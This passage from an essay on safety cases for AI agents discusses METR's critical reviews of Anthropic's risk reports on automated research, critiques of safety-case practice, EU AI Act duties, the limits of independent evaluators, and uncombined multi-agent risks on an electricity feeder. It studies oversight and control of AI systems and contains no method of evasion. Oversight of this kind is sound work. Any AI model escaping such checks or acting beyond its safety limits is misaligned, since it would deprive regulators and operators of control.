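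A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The solar agent's safety case has a similar weakness. If its commands do little harm mainly because they are small, the utility cannot use the agent's good record to justify raising the limit from 50 kilowatts to 5,000.

In two other reviews, METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but questioned the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of an Anthropic model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own evaluations, had changed its answer. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)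 that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A regulator who read only the conclusions would have seen three agreements and missed the disagreements about evidence. Those disagreements matter more for the next model, because a method that was right for weak reasons could easily be wrong later.

### Confirmation bias, paperwork and false precision

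Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would instead ask them to look for ways it could be unsafe. The usual reply is to record defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and have someone outside the project look for more. A project team may list only the doubts it has already answered. The outside reviewer helps only if they can see the raw evidence and delay the launch.

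A safety case can become mere paperwork, as it did for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. It also left many hazards open or unclassified, and most people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that the people running the aircraft would write and use. By that standard, Anthropic's 186-page report is a lot for anyone to check, although a short report that left out the evidence would be worse.

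Numbers can make an argument look more certain than it is. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety case and found that each could give implausible results. The solar example has the same problem on a small scale. The limits for the agent and the check each have 95% confidence, so the product of the two limits is guaranteed only 90% confidence, and one wrong assumption about the records matters far more than that drop. Replacing numbers with words does not solve this, because readers may disagree about how likely "somewhat unlikely" is. It is better to show how the answer changes when each assumption fails.

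Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers should first produce and publish much more evidence. This is persuasive for catastrophic misalignment, which has no settled method of measurement, but less so for voltage on a feeder, where engineers know the limit and can measure whether the agent keeps to it.

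### Who can require the evidence

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general legal requirement for a safety case. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and show that it is suitably accurate, robust and secure. An organisation that deploys one must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties would produce much of the material for a safety case, but the Act does not require an argument that connects it.

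The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them that July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which depend on whether a system stands alone or is part of a regulated product.

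| Use | High-risk under the Act? | Duties apply from | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity or water supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 | The supplier itself |
| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 | The supplier itself |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 | An approved independent body |
| Trading shares | Not listed | – | The firm, under trading rules |
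| Setting fishing quotas | Not listed | – | Nobody under the Act |

The solar agent probably counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. If so, its supplier can assess its own compliance. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing an agent's underlying model is such a change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment expands the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office, so some of those regulators will be in Brussels.

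Sector regulators often have stronger powers, as they do over medical devices and trading algorithms. They know the equipment and can usually withdraw permission to operate. But an agent's activity may extend beyond a regulator's authority. In the United States, federal reliability standards mostly cover the high-voltage network, so state regulators would usually oversee an agent on a local feeder.

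Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for agents, like that in aviation and car safety, where the worst possible failure determines how much evidence a developer must provide. An agent that summarises alarms would then need much less testing than one that opens switches, but nobody has yet worked out the grades.

### Who can check it

Independent evaluators can examine what regulators lack the staff or expertise to judge, but the developer usually decides what they see. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced much wider access. Six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限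 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Wider access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could at least disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. Cotra thinks outside scientists should ideally be able to read an evaluator's evidence and judge it for themselves, which these redactions largely prevent.

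Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the strongest, because even an excellent evaluator cannot stop a deployment by writing a critical report. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence shows that its reviews are still useful. A utility could avoid part of the problem by having its regulator choose the evaluator and guarantee access to the test data.

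### Agents that nobody can test together

Suppose three companies each control some of the solar systems on the feeder, and each has an agent with a sound safety case. The highest voltage is 1.040. All three agents read it at the same moment, and each proposes a change that would raise it by 0.005. Each company's check predicts 1.045 and approves the change. Together the changes raise the voltage to 1.055, which is over the limit.

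Every agent and check has worked as its safety case claimed. Each case assumed that nobody else would change exports at the same time, and no company could provide evidence for that on its own. If the high voltage damages a customer's equipment, each company can show that its own change was safe.

This is the federated tier of Reid and colleagues' three, so shared rules could close the gap. The network operator might divide the available 0.010 among the companies, giving each about 0.0033. That works whatever the agents do, but wastes capacity when only one company wants to export more. Or the operator could make the agents take turns and wait for a new meter reading after each command. The first two changes would bring the voltage to 1.050, and the check would reject the third. Many modern inverters can also reduce their own output as the voltage rises, which protects the feeder even if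 the agents never communicate.

Someone has to be responsible for the combined safety case. The AI Act places its duties on the supplier and deployer of each system. A supplier must document how its system interacts with other AI systems where relevant, but the Act does not require anyone to test all the agents on an electricity feeder together. The network operator can disconnect a solar installation but may have no right to inspect the agent that controls it. A regulator could require the operator to write a safety case for the whole feeder, and require every company that connects an agent to provide logs, join tests in a shared environment and accept a common stop command.

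That arrangement needs an operator with power over every participant. An exchange can halt trading in its own market, but the same agents may be selling related assets on other exchanges and abroad. An open environment may have no operator, so an organisation's safety case can honestly claim only that its own agent will stay within set limits and stop when its owner tells it to.
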